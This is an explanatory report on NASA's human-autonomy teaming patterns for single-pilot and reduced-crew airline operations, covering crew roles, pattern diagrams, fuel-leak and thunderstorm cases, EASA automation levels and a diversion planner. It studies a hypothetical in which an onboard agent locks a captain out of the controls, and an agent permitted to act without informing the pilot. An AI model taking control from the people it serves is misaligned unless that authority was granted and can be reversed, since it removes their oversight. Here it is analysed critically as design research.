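# Human-Autonomy Teaming Patterns in Flight Following and Reduced-Crew Flying

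## Who does what in an airliner, and what changes with one pilot

In human-autonomy teaming, people and an automated agent depend on each other and coordinate to finish a shared task. NASA and several partners applied this idea to airline flying between 2012 and 2018, when they studied whether a single pilot could fly an airliner with help from software and people on the ground. The researchers drew teaming patterns, reusable diagrams of the people, agents and tools in a task and the links between them. They also built a ground station around related ideas and tried it out with dispatchers and pilots. European researchers have since examined a more modest scheme, in which the second pilot stays on board but rests for part of the cruise. In both schemes, it matters whether the person left in charge knows enough about what is happening and can still act on it.

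### The people on an ordinary flight

US airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit and name one of them pilot in command, under the Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Composition of flight crew*, which was still in force in February 2026. The European rule requires two pilots for commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and for all turbojets, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

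At any moment, one of the two pilots is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The captain or the first officer can hold either role, and they exchange roles aloud, one handing over and the other accepting. The FAA's *AC 120-71B* (2017), its guidance on cockpit procedure, makes the pilot flying responsible for the aircraft's path and energy even when the autopilot is steering. The pilot flying should hand over control before attending to anything distracting. The pilot monitoring watches the same path, monitors the aircraft's systems, and usually talks to air traffic control, the ground service that keeps aircraft apart and clears their routes and altitudes.

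Monitoring includes a duty to intervene. If the aircraft drifts above the correct slope on approach to the runway, the pilot monitoring calls out the deviation, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the slope. If the pilot flying does not respond to two such calls in a row, the airline's procedures may direct the pilot monitoring to announce a takeover, abandon the landing and climb away.

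A dispatcher in the airline's operations centre plans the flight and then follows it. Under the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher and captain are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The dispatcher must then monitor its progress, pass on whatever the crew needs for safety, and cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. The captain has full authority over the aircraft while it is flying. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) describes the same division of responsibility as current practice.

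In flight following, dispatchers monitor flights from the ground after take-off and help crews when conditions change. According to *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* (Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, 2017), each dispatcher handles about 20 aircraft, all in different phases of flight. Dispatchers need the same knowledge of aviation as airline pilots, but not the same flying skills. They do much of their work in the hours before departure, when they work out the route, fuel and aircraft weight. After take-off, they mostly watch and relay information until an equipment fault or a closed airport forces a change of plan.

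### What the second pilot is for

In the 1950s an airliner typically carried a captain, a first officer, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios removed the need for the radio operator, inertial navigation for the navigator, and more reliable engines and better monitoring tools for the flight engineer. Matessa and colleagues point out that the two remaining pilots took over the work of the other three, with equipment that made it light enough to absorb. They expected going from two pilots to one to be harder, because a single pilot will sometimes need another person to help think through a problem, and because a single pilot can fall ill.

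The second pilot shares the workload. In an emergency, one pilot flies while the other runs the checklist or arranges a new destination. Cross-checking, in which one crew member verifies the other's actions and decisions, is harder to replace. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, call it a cornerstone of flying with more than one pilot. They expect aircraft systems to take over some predictable checks, with the rest left to the pilot's self-checking. Self-checking can miss errors because whatever misled the pilot the first time, such as fatigue or a misheard instruction, is still present the second time.

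The second pilot can also take over if the first is incapacitated, meaning partly or completely unable to do the job. Incapacitation can be as obvious as a collapse or as subtle as slow and confused responses. The second pilot has to notice the subtle kind before taking over, which is one reason for the rule of two unanswered calls.

Pilots have to be trained to work together this way. Airlines had learned this by the 1970s, according to Shively, Lachter and colleagues in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. Aircraft had become reliable enough that most new accidents were traced to the crew. One United crew ran out of fuel, and a faulty landing-gear indicator fatally distracted an Eastern crew. The response was crew resource management, which trains crews to use all available people, information and equipment to fly safely and efficiently. For instance, a pilot about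 to change an autopilot setting states the intention, waits for the other pilot to verify it, and makes the change, and then both watch the result. Crews also learn to shift tasks when one member is overloaded, and junior members learn to speak up. The training is based on the assumption that individuals will make mistakes, and it makes the team responsible for catching them.

The two-pilot cockpit is an imperfect standard. The FAA identifies inadequate monitoring and cross-checking as a weakness, and observes that people are poor at watching for errors that rarely occur. A reduced crew has to perform as well as two pilots actually do, given these lapses.

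### One pilot throughout, or one pilot at a time

In reduced-crew operations, an airliner flies with fewer pilots at the controls than today's rules require, for all or part of a flight. Single-pilot operations are the extreme case, with one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) keep two pilots on board but let one rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. *Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023) lists the conditions: the autopilot must be engaged, there must be no serious fault, and the pilots must brief each other at every change. The crew can return to two-pilot flying at any time, unless one pilot is incapacitated.

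The pilots' association ECA says the defining difference between eMCO and single-pilot operations is that eMCO has a full two-pilot crew on board, and it wants regulators to treat the two separately. That seems right, because a pilot flying alone in eMCO can call on a colleague, who may be asleep a few metres away, whereas in single-pilot operations help has to come from software or over a data link. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has concluded that research could not sufficiently demonstrate that even eMCO, with current cockpits, is as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

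### NASA's concept of 2016

NASA used "reduced crew" to mean either one pilot on a domestic flight or two on a long-haul flight, with one of them often resting. Shively, Brandt and colleagues described the roles in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*. The pilot on board is the captain and decides when to call on automation or on the ground. Onboard automation takes over much of the pilot monitoring's routine work, such as entering data in the flight management computer, helping with checklists and validating the captain's inputs.

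With one pilot, the dispatcher has more to do. Besides following many flights, the dispatcher draws up new flight plans, clears them with air traffic control and sends them to the aircraft, work that the pilots share today. The captain can also call the dispatcher with questions that would once have gone to the first officer, such as what a caution light means or how much fuel a delay will burn. Software on the ground makes this feasible, at least in principle, by monitoring all the flights and alerting the dispatcher to the ones that need attention.

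A flight with a serious problem, such as an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure, may need more help than a dispatcher handling many other flights can give. The airline then assigns it a ground pilot, who supports only that flight and can fly it remotely if necessary. If the captain is incapacitated, the ground pilot becomes pilot in command.

Matessa and colleagues sorted the demands on this system by the state of the pilot and the flight. With a fit pilot and a normal flight, cockpit automation can supply most of the help. A fit pilot with a failing aircraft will probably want help from a person on the ground. If the pilot is incapacitated, a ground operator has to take command and land the aircraft through its automation, and may need colleagues if the aircraft is also in trouble. The airline could train every ground operator for all of this work or, as NASA researchers also proposed,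 keep ground pilots as specialists for flights in trouble and leave everything else to ground associates.

Cost favours having one person on the ground follow many flights. Matessa and colleagues estimated that removing the first officer would save roughly half the cost of the cockpit crew, which is worthwhile only if the new ground staff and equipment cost less than that. Rutten and colleagues reject assigning a ground operator to a single flight from start to finish, because it saves no labour and makes communication harder. But a specialist who joins a flight only when it is in trouble starts out knowing little about it. The delay in communication between air and ground also matters. Matessa and colleagues listed a delay of 40 seconds for the communications of the day, and 0.3 seconds for full single-pilot operations about twenty years later.

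### Four problems with automation

All of this gives automation more work, and automation has well-known faults. Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, named four that they hoped teaming would reduce. A climb at high altitude can illustrate all four.

A pilot can select an autopilot mode that holds a chosen rate of climb. The FAA mentions using this mode in thin air, where the engines have little thrust to spare, as a risk. Unless another protection intervenes, the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold the rate, and the aircraft loses speed. The automation is brittle because it works well within the conditions its designers planned for but needs a human outside them. It is also opaque, because a short label on the instrument panel shows which mode is active but not that the chosen climb rate requires more thrust than the engines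 can deliver.

The pilot, meanwhile, has seen the mode work on hundreds of climbs and has stopped watching it closely. This is miscalibrated trust, meaning trust that does not match how reliable the system is in the current situation. Trust can also be too low, leading people to refuse automation that would have helped them. Eventually the speed falls so low that the pilot must take over, and has to work out what happened before knowing what to do. Human-factors researchers call such a person "out of the loop". Automation that lightens the work and improves routine performance often makes recovery from its own failures worse.

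Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, linked these problems to a serial layout, in which the automation sits between the person and the aircraft. Under teaming, the operator and the automation work on the task side by side. The operator can negotiate with the automation and so supply the flexibility it lacks. The automation presents its reasons and confidence in the operator's terms, which should make it less opaque and help the operator judge when to trust it. The operator also directs the automation, on the theory that giving directions keeps the operator aware of the situation.

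These are design proposals, and they conflict to some extent. Reading reasons and negotiating take time, and a lone pilot facing a fire warning has little of it.

### How a team differs from a division of labour

In their paper on crew resource management, Shively, Lachter and colleagues follow Cuevas and co-workers (2007) in defining a human-autonomy team as a "dynamic, interdependent coupling" of human operators and automated systems that must collaborate to complete a task. Interdependence is what separates a team from a mere division of tasks, in which the person and the machine can each do their share with little information about the other's. Team members keep each other informed, check each other and move work between them as the load changes.

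If a passenger has a heart attack, under a division of labour the software picks the nearest suitable airport and the pilot flies there. In a team, the pilot can tell the software that a town near a more distant airport has a better hospital, a fact missing from its database, and the software can work out how much extra time and fuel the longer flight would take. Shively and colleagues use much the same case to argue that information has to flow in both directions. They also want working agreements to settle the division of duties beforehand. These agreements can make responsibility conditional. For example, the automation may follow the route by itself but must alert the operator if it detects a hazard.

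The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett says in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that systems whose parts depend on each other are harder to design than independent ones. This is a drawback of teaming, and a simple division of labour may be good enough where the tasks are separate.

According to *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, most researchers hold that an autonomous teammate, unlike automation, can set its own goals and act without human direction. Little of what NASA built for the ground station would qualify as a teammate by that definition, and Shively conceded in 2021 that "automation, not AI" was perhaps the better label. The argument for teaming does not depend on the label, because it concerns the interaction between the person and the machine, which an experimenter can observe.

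### What "informed" and "in control" mean, and how to measure them

As used here, "informed" means having situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the high-altitude climb, an informed person sees the speed fall, connects it with the autopilot mode, and realises that the aircraft will soon be too slow.

The most direct way to test operators' awareness is to ask them a question, such as which flight is heading for a storm, and compare the answer with the simulator's record. Experimenters either pause the simulator to ask or ask while the work continues. The question can, however, draw attention to something the operator had missed. Self-ratings are easier to collect but are a weaker measure of awareness. The FAA warns that pilots often do not know that their monitoring has slipped, so a pilot can give a confident rating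 despite a poor grasp of events. Ratings are better suited to workload, because the person's own sense of effort is part of what researchers want to know.

Other measures rely on behaviour. An eye tracker records whether a pilot looked at the airspeed, and for how long, but people under time pressure can look at an instrument without taking it in. Response time runs from an alert to the first action. A short response time is ambiguous, because an operator who immediately accepts every recommendation is also fast. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by planting an error, such as having the software recommend an airport whose runway is too short, and recording whether the operator catches it and how long that takes.

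Control requires authority, which is the right to decide or act, including the right to override another team member. Authority alone is not enough. Shively asks for "meaningful" control, which is more than being able to hit a red button. He defines it as being able to make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect people want or prevent one they don't. In his questionnaire, operators rate from 1 to 7 whether they had the response options they needed, enough time, a workable interface, the necessary information and a low enough workload, and then whether they felt in control overall. Like other self-ratings, these can mislead, because people can feel in control of a situation they have misread.

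A stricter test is whether an override would take effect in time. For a person on the ground the condition is roughly

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide and act + delay of the link < time until the harm can no longer be prevented.

An experimenter can stage a failure with a known deadline and see whether the operator responds in time. Adding up the delays also identifies cases where training cannot help. If an aircraft needs a correction within 30 seconds, a ground pilot with a link that takes 40 seconds cannot supply it, whatever authority the airline has granted.

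## How teaming patterns are drawn, and what analysis on paper shows

NASA's concept lists the roles of the people and automation around a single pilot, but does not specify who calls whom when a fuel tank leaks, or what the software may do before anyone has approved it. In 2016 the NASA researchers worked through such questions on paper, using a method that began in architecture.

### From buildings to cockpits

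In *A Pattern Language* (1977), the architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues described towns and buildings as combinations of recurring problems, each with the core of a solution that a designer can reuse and adapt. Kent Beck and Ward Cunningham brought the idea to software in 1987. Programmers who know a pattern can reuse a design that others have tried and refer to it by name with colleagues. Software catalogues usually give each pattern a name, a problem, a solution and a list of consequences. An engineer needs the consequences to choose between two patterns for the same problem.

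In their 2016 paper, Shively and colleagues hoped patterns would bring the same benefits to human-autonomy teaming. They chose reduced-crew flying as the test case because it replaces one member of a closely knit team with automation. Programmers normally write down a software pattern after it has worked in many programs, but the NASA patterns were closer to hypotheses because no airline had flown passengers with one pilot and NASA's kind of ground support. Nobody yet knew the patterns' consequences.

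The drawing scheme came from presentations that Schulte, Neerincx and Lange gave in 2015 to HFM-247, a NATO working group on human-autonomy teaming. NASA belonged to the group, and Shively (2017), in *Tech Activity Update*, told the group that developing patterns was one of NASA's four goals. The others were a conceptual model of teaming, tests of its principles and a reusable software agent.

### The work first, then the team

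An analyst who follows the scheme describes the work before the team. The work objective is the purpose that prompts the work, such as dealing with a fuel leak. The work process is whatever achieves that purpose, and the analyst treats it as a black box at this stage. Its inputs are information (such as a clearance from air traffic control), supplies (such as fuel), and the conditions of the surrounding airspace. Its output is an action on a work object, such as setting a lower target speed for the aircraft.

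In slides from July 2016, Shively and colleagues drew an airline's operations as three such processes side by side, one each for the flight, the airline's ground operations and air traffic control. The aircraft sends position data and voice messages. Ground operations sends back alerts and new routes, and air traffic control sends back clearances and traffic information.

The analyst then draws the team inside the box, using three kinds of symbols. A human operator is a person with a role in the work. A cognitive agent is software with some ability to diagnose, plan or choose. An automated tool, such as a fuel sensor or pump, does a fixed job.

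Lines between the symbols show links between the parties. A communication link carries only information. A supervisory link means that one party directs or delegates and the other carries out the task. A cooperative link means that the parties work together and neither is in charge. Supervisory and cooperative links also carry information in both directions, so they need no separate communication link. A box around several symbols means that they are in the same place, such as the aircraft or the dispatch office.

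How the analyst words the objective can affect who appears in the pattern. For their first case, the NASA researchers wrote "manage the fuel leak". Elsewhere in the paper, they gave the objective of every reduced-crew flight as getting the aircraft safely to the best airport possible for the airline, usually its destination. An analyst who took the narrower objective literally might stop once the valves were in the right position and leave the dispatcher out.

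### A fuel leak in seven steps

Shively and colleagues built their diagram by working through a scenario step by step, adding a symbol or a line whenever a step required one. In the scenario, the left fuel tank starts to leak on a flight from San Francisco to Boston. The captain is the only pilot on board, and a dispatcher follows the flight from the ground.

In step 1, onboard automation detects that the tanks are out of balance and alerts the captain and the dispatcher. The lines to both people are communication links because the automation only passes on a fact. The researchers drew the automation as a tool because a simple sensor could do this.

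In step 2, the captain asks the automation for a diagnosis, and it reports a leak in the left tank. The request delegates work to the automation, so the link between them becomes supervisory. Inferring the cause of an imbalance takes some intelligence, so the researchers redrew the automation as a cognitive agent. The symbol depends on the automation's job at that moment, so the equipment on the aircraft may be the same in both steps.

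In step 3, the captain tells the agent to manage the fuel. The agent opens the cross-feed, which connects the two sides of the fuel system, and turns off the pumps on the right, so that the engines draw on the leaking tank while it still has fuel. The captain supervises the agent, and the agent supervises the valves and pumps, which are tools.

In step 4, the captain contacts the dispatcher about the need to divert. Their link is cooperative because they are jointly responsible for the flight and neither works for the other. In step 5, the dispatcher asks planning software on the ground for a diversion. That link is supervisory, and the software counts as an agent because it uses several strategies to find a plan. Step 6 uses the cooperative link from step 4 again. The dispatcher sends the plan to the aircraft, and the captain inspects it and agrees.

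In step 7, the captain asks the onboard agent to arrange the diversion with air traffic control. The agent reports that the controllers have approved it, and the captain tells the agent to carry it out. This adds another cooperative link between the agent and the controllers. The captain and controllers share responsibility for the flight's safety, and the captain has delegated the captain's side of that work to the agent.

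Overlaying the seven drawings produces the base pattern. In it, two people cooperate, each supervises an agent, and an onboard agent deals directly with air traffic control.

The drawing shows that nobody checks the agent's diagnosis. The agent decides in step 2 that the left tank is leaking and acts on that conclusion in step 3. The dispatcher has known of the imbalance since step 1 but does not join the discussion until step 4. If the agent picks the wrong tank, the engines burn the good fuel while the rest drains away, yet the drawn pattern is the same as for a correct diagnosis. With two pilots in the cockpit, one could have verified the diagnosis before the other touched the pumps. To restore that cross-check, a designer could add a line from the dispatcher to the diagnosis, or require the agent to show the captain the readings behind its conclusion.

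### What a thunderstorm changes

A pattern drawn from one event may fit only that event, so the researchers tested it on another. In the second event, a thunderstorm grows across the path of a flight from San Francisco to Chicago. This time the software on the ground detects the problem first and alerts the dispatcher, who tells the captain. The dispatcher requests a modified flight plan from the software and sends it to the aircraft. The captain asks air traffic control for clearance, but the controllers refuse because the flight must be delayed another six minutes to fit a new arrival slot.

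The captain then asks the onboard agent how to lose six minutes, and the agent offers two options. Slowing down saves fuel, but the storm may move or grow. Flying past the storm and holding on the far side burns more fuel but carries less risk of a further detour. The captain chooses to hold, gets clearance and tells the agent to set the autopilot for the hold.

Nearly all of this fits the base pattern. The two differences are that the captain negotiates with the controllers, which the agent did in the fuel leak, and that the onboard automation never communicates directly with the dispatcher. The pattern therefore still applies when a different party detects the problem, and even when air traffic control refuses a request.

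The fit between the pattern and the cases proves less than it might seem to. Shively and colleagues called it "perhaps unsurprising", because NASA's concept had already fixed who the people were, what automation they had and how responsibility was divided. The same people wrote the concept, the cases and the pattern, so agreement among the three shows that the researchers were consistent. A case from outside the concept would have been a harder test. The paper also has a small inconsistency in the thunderstorm case, where it gives the outcome as a diversion to another airport but the steps describe a delayed arrival at Chicago.

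### A pilot whom the agent locks out

The third case did break the pattern. It was designed for situations in which pilots become incapacitated or, in rare instances such as Germanwings 9525, threaten their own aircraft. In it, a flight from Denver is on final approach to Washington's National Airport. At 424 feet the captain disconnects the autopilot and turns north, towards the White House, instead of south.

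Onboard automation detects the deviation and alerts the captain and the dispatcher, and air traffic control tells the captain to correct course. The agent works out the point of no return and warns the captain that it will take away the controls unless the captain corrects course by then. The captain does not, so the agent locks the captain out, alerts the dispatcher, changes the transponder code and steers back on course. It then tells the dispatcher what it has done. Shively and colleagues assume that the dispatcher has the power to give control back to the captain and decides against it. They presume that the agent would then cooperate with the dispatcher, or that the dispatcher would take over its supervision.

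The most drastic change in the exercise alters only one line on the diagram. The line still joins the onboard agent and the captain, but now the agent supervises the captain. The paper is not quite consistent about their earlier relationship. In one place the captain supervised the agent, and in another the two cooperated. Schulte's scheme made no provision for software in charge of a person, and it reserved the choice of the work objective for people.

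This pattern also fits poorly with the rest of NASA's thinking. It makes the agent pilot in command, a role that NASA's concept gives to a ground pilot. In their July 2016 slides, Shively and colleagues placed ultimate responsibility with the human and concluded that the human should give the automation explicit direction. One way to reconcile the two is that the dispatcher, who is also human, can reverse the lockout.

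That defence takes time, but the White House is less than 30 seconds from the point where the captain turns. With the 40-second delay that Matessa and colleagues listed, a message from the dispatcher would arrive after the aircraft had reached the White House, so the agent has to act alone, at least at first. Even over a much faster link, the dispatcher would need time to understand why the captain had turned.

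The dispatcher's power to return the controls matters most when the agent is wrong. Suppose that the captain turned north to avoid another aircraft. In another set of slides from 2016, Shively and colleagues had ruled out automation that guesses at the pilot's intentions, and the lockout involves no such guess, because it depends only on the course and a deadline. But a rule that ignores intentions would lock out a captain making an evasive turn as well as one making an attack. The captain avoiding the other aircraft would need the controls back within seconds, from a dispatcher who could not see that aircraft.

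The European and international pilots' associations reject the idea behind such a lockout. They hold that AI must support pilots and not replace them, with humans in full control and accountable in all operations (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). That is easy to accept as a general rule for a healthy crew, but it does not solve the Washington case, in which the human in full control is the danger and the only other human is too far away to act in time. Anyone who rejects the lockout has to either accept the loss in that case or keep a second pilot on board.

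### Labels for skill and management

The researchers also report spending "considerable time debating" which automation was an agent and which was a tool, and what type of link joined each pair. To make these choices less arbitrary, they analyzed the fuel leak again using three existing scales.

Endsley's levels grade situation awareness, and Sheridan's grade automation from 1 (the human does everything) to 10 (the computer decides and acts without regard to the human). NOTECHS is a European framework for assessing airline pilots' non-technical skills, including cooperation, management and decision-making. Its decision-making category starts with identifying the problem, followed by generating options, selecting one and reviewing the outcome.

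The researchers turned these into short labels. A letter on a link stands for the kind of interaction between the parties: C for cooperation, D for joint decision-making and M for management. A letter and number on an agent stand for what the agent can do.

| Step in the fuel leak | Label on the link | Label on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | None | None |
| 2. Diagnosis | M, captain to agent | D1: identifies the problem |
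| 3. Fuel management | M, agent to aircraft systems | M9: informs the captain only if necessary |
| 4 and 6. Decision to divert, agreement on the plan | C/D/M, captain and dispatcher | None |
| 5. Diversion planning | M, dispatcher to agent | D3: selects an option |
| 7. Clearance and execution | M, captain to agent; D, agent and air traffic control | D3: selects an option |

The triple label C/D/M describes the fullest relationship in the pattern, which is between the captain and the dispatcher. They are aware of each other's needs (C), the captain draws out the options for diverting (D), and the captain delegates the choice of airport to the dispatcher (M). This link between two people is the closest in the labelled pattern to the relationship between two pilots, and no agent has a link like it.

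M9 deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Level 9 is the second-highest on Sheridan's scale, and at that level the computer decides whether the human needs to be told about an action. The agent may therefore move fuel away from, or towards, a leak without telling the captain. The captain did ask the agent to manage the fuel, and a lone pilot may welcome the silence, but the captain decides in the next step whether to divert and needs to know how much usable fuel is left. Without the label, a reader would see only a supervisory line and could easily assume that the captain is kept informed. The best argument for the labels is that they expose a questionable design choice while it is still easy to change.

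The letter M is ambiguous because it means a NOTECHS category on a link and a Sheridan level on an agent. D1 and D3 look like a lower and a higher grade, but in NOTECHS they are parts of one decision. An agent that selects an airport very well may be poor at diagnosing a leak. The final diagram labels the onboard agent with only D3 and M9, so it no longer shows D1, or that the captain relied on the agent's diagnosis.

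A larger omission is Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The researchers had meant to use them to describe how much the agents are aware of, but the finished pattern has no awareness labels for either the agents or the people. The diagram shows in some detail who manages whom, but not whether the captain knows what is going on.

### Two kinds of cooperation, and no mark for authority

Shively and colleagues report that they found it hard to choose the right level of detail for their diagrams. Very general symbols hide distinctions that matter, and very specific ones produce a complicated diagram that fits only one case.

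Their example is the cooperative link, which covers two arrangements. A ground operator and a pilot may search together for the best airport, with no fixed division of the task. Or an agent may draw up a list of airports while the operator strikes some out and adds new requirements, so that each has a separate part of the job. The same line represents both arrangements, but they need different designs. Two people sharing a task need a good way to talk, and can cope if one of them forgets whose turn it is. When an agent produces lists, the operator needs a screen for deleting an airport and seeing why another has moved up, and both sides need a way to tell which list is current. The researchers left open whether the notation should separate the two arrangements, and thought that drawing more patterns would answer the question.

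They were more certain that the drawing had to show how much authority each party holds. This had only been implicit in acts of delegation, and the third case convinced them to add it. They also suspected that a single pattern might be enough for normal operations, with a family of patterns for other operations.

It seems to me that a single number for authority would not repair the Washington diagram.

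A designer would have to state what each party may decide, under what conditions and until when, and who can reverse the decision. In that case the agent may take the controls only after the deadline passes, and the dispatcher may hand them back at any time. The captain apparently has no way to appeal. Adding a column for reversal would lead a reviewer to ask whether that is intended.

### Other ways to write authority down

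Neerincx, one of the originators of the scheme, has since worked on diagrams that include authority. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, divides each decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and assigns a level of automation to each stage. The eight levels come from an earlier NASA scale, and the paper gives them names. At level 4, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the human picks one. At level 6, "goal delegation", the human sets goals, the software acts, and the human can intervene only once the action has begun. The paper also classes the human at each level as in the loop, on it (watching and able to intervene) or out of it.

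The team tried this on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts used one interface built for level 4 and another built for level 6 in a scenario with growing time pressure, and did not prefer either one throughout. The researchers then drew a mixed pattern in which the software observes and interprets at level 6 and ranks possible actions for the human. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself but waits for approval before any safety-critical action. Two more experts judged that version. The result is plausible but thinly supported, because the study gathered only four experts' opinions and did not measure how well anyone performed.

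In the fuel leak case, the mixed pattern would let the agent detect and diagnose the leak without being asked, but would not let it operate the valves until the captain approved. NASA's M9 agent, by contrast, needs one general instruction and may then act without reporting. A reviewer can see this difference immediately when the diagram gives a level for each stage.

The naval pattern's "human-approved" execution would need care in a cockpit, because it starts either when the human approves or when a visible countdown runs out. A captain who lets the countdown expire may have read the proposal and be content with it, may be too busy flying to look, or may be unconscious. The system would treat all three cases as consent. Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion over who is in control and excessive reliance on the software as drawbacks of their pattern. A software engineer would expect a pattern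 catalogue to list such consequences, but NASA's 2016 diagrams did not.

Regulators need categories to decide how much evidence a manufacturer must supply. In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA distinguished assistance to humans (level 1), human-AI teaming (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). At level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically. The user gives up some authority but oversees everything, can override the system at any time and remains accountable.

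EASA divides this level into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps users reach their own goal, and tasks are divided in advance. In collaboration, the human and system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go, which requires communication and a shared understanding of the situation. In EASA's example of collaboration, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. The pilot leaves the throttles alone, and no task belongs to both at once.

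EASA and NASA mean different things by cooperation. EASA describes it as following "a directive approach", which makes it resemble NASA's supervisory link. NASA's cooperative link is nearer to what EASA calls collaboration, so an engineer who used the EASA paper to interpret "cooperative" on a NASA diagram would get roughly the wrong relationship.

EASA's levels, however, show the authority problem that NASA's symbols hid. The agent that manages fuel at the captain's request would fit level 2A, provided that the captain can override it. The agent in the Washington case would not fit level 2 with the captain as its user, because the captain can no longer override it. If the user is instead the dispatcher, who can step in, the case looks like level 3A, where the system has full authority under remote monitoring. The same agent can move from one level to another within half a minute. These comparisons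 are only analogies, since the 2024 paper covers machine learning and NASA's agents need not use it.

The European scheme was not yet final in 2026. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described level 2 as automatic decisions or actions "under human oversight" and level 3 as operation with little or no human intervention in real time. In June it had published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extended the guidance to level 3 and to further AI techniques, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that EASA put forward in November 2025 were also still a proposal. In the September paper, EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. That question is a good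 one to ask about the dispatcher in the Washington case.

### What a pattern can reveal before anyone builds the system

According to Shively and colleagues, researchers can use patterns to describe an existing team, engineers can reuse them in a new design, and reviewers can run a difficult case through a pattern to find where an agent lacks autonomy or authority. The third use produced their most valuable result, that an agent without authority over the captain cannot save the flight in the Washington case. The case does not show whether granting that authority would make flying safer overall, which depends on how often captains turn dangerous and how often the agent would lock out a captain who was right.

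A reviewer can also delete a line and see what stops working. If the data and voice links are removed in the fuel leak example, the captain still has the onboard agent, the diagnosis and the fuel system, but loses both the dispatcher and the diversion software, because the software runs on the ground. Steps 4 to 6 can then no longer be carried out. The airline would have to put a planner on board as well, or accept that a lone captain with a leaking tank will choose an airport unaided. Finding this problem takes only pencil and paper, and it costs much less to find before the software is built.

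Drawing the pattern for more than one flight also reveals a bottleneck at the dispatcher. NASA's diagrams each show one aircraft, but a dispatcher follows about 20, and a line of storms near Chicago will affect several at a time. When the thunderstorm pattern is repeated for five flights, five cooperative links end at one person. The drawing doesn't show how many flights it would take for the dispatcher to fall behind, because it doesn't include how long each link lasts or how much work a person can handle.

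A diagram also doesn't show how people will use the links it gives them. In step 6 of the fuel leak, the captain inspects the new flight plan and agrees to it. One captain might check the runway length, the weather and the fuel on arrival. Another, having seen a hundred good plans from the same software, might glance at the name of the airport and press the button. Both follow the pattern, but only the first would catch a bad plan. To find out how captains or dispatchers will use a design, researchers have to build the software and test it with people. NASA did this with a ground station for flight following, and Shively (2017) reported the work in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* to the same NATO group that had supplied the drawing scheme.

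## The prototype: a diversion planner that can be questioned and redirected

In the fuel-leak pattern, a dispatcher asks software on the ground for a new destination. The diagram doesn't show what the dispatcher sees on the screen or can change. NASA had to decide both when it built its ground station, which Brandt, Lachter and colleagues described in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017). They focused on the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), a diversion planner that ranks possible airports for a flight in trouble.

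### Three principles from crew training

The designers worked from three principles. The first is two-way communication, in which the operator and the software exchange goals and reasons in a language both can use. The second is transparency, meaning the software shows what it is doing, why, and what information it is using. The third is operator direction, meaning the operator decides which tasks to hand to the automation and can change the division as the situation changes.

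Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming* (2018), trace all three to crew resource management, the training that teaches pilots to work as a crew. Members of a good crew understand what the others are doing, and those with different information talk about how to reach their goals. One person is responsible for the final decision and makes it openly. Software that follows the same practices has to infer less about what the operator wants, because the operator states it.

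The change also responded to feedback from people who tried an earlier version of the station. They found the planner useful but hard to understand. One of them could not tell whether it was favouring weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgment. When operators cannot see the reasons for a ranking, they can do little except trust it or ignore it.

### From damaged aircraft to sick passengers

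The diversion planner grew out of the Emergency Landing Planner, a cockpit aid that NASA developed between 2007 and 2012. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues introduced it in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (2009). Once pilots have regained control of a damaged aircraft, they have to decide where to land. The choice depends on how the aircraft now handles, as well as on distance, weather and runways.

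Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues explain the method in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (2011). The software scatters 1,000 points through the surrounding airspace and joins each to its 100 nearest neighbours, creating about 100,000 possible links. It estimates the risk of flying each link and looks for the safest routes with A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising links first. The search typically examines only about a fifth of the links and produces a ranked list of routes in under six seconds, so the software can update the list whenever the aircraft moves or the weather changes. A second search, on a denser network around the chosen route, makes the path shorter and smoother.

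In slides from 2017, Lachter and colleagues give the core of the risk estimate. For one leg of a route, the probability of success is

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S)^D

where D is the distance in nautical miles, P(stable) is the chance of getting safely through one mile of stable flight, P(weather) is the corresponding chance for light weather, and S evidently scales the severity of the weather. Take invented values of 0.9999 for P(stable) and 0.9995 for P(weather). A 50-mile leg then has a 0.995 chance of success in clear air, where S is 0, and 0.946 where S is 2. The planner multiplies the legs to rate the route. It rates a runway in the same way, by multiplying separate probabilities for its length, width, surface and crosswind, among others. Because it multiplies them, one very bad factor ruins a runway however good the rest are.

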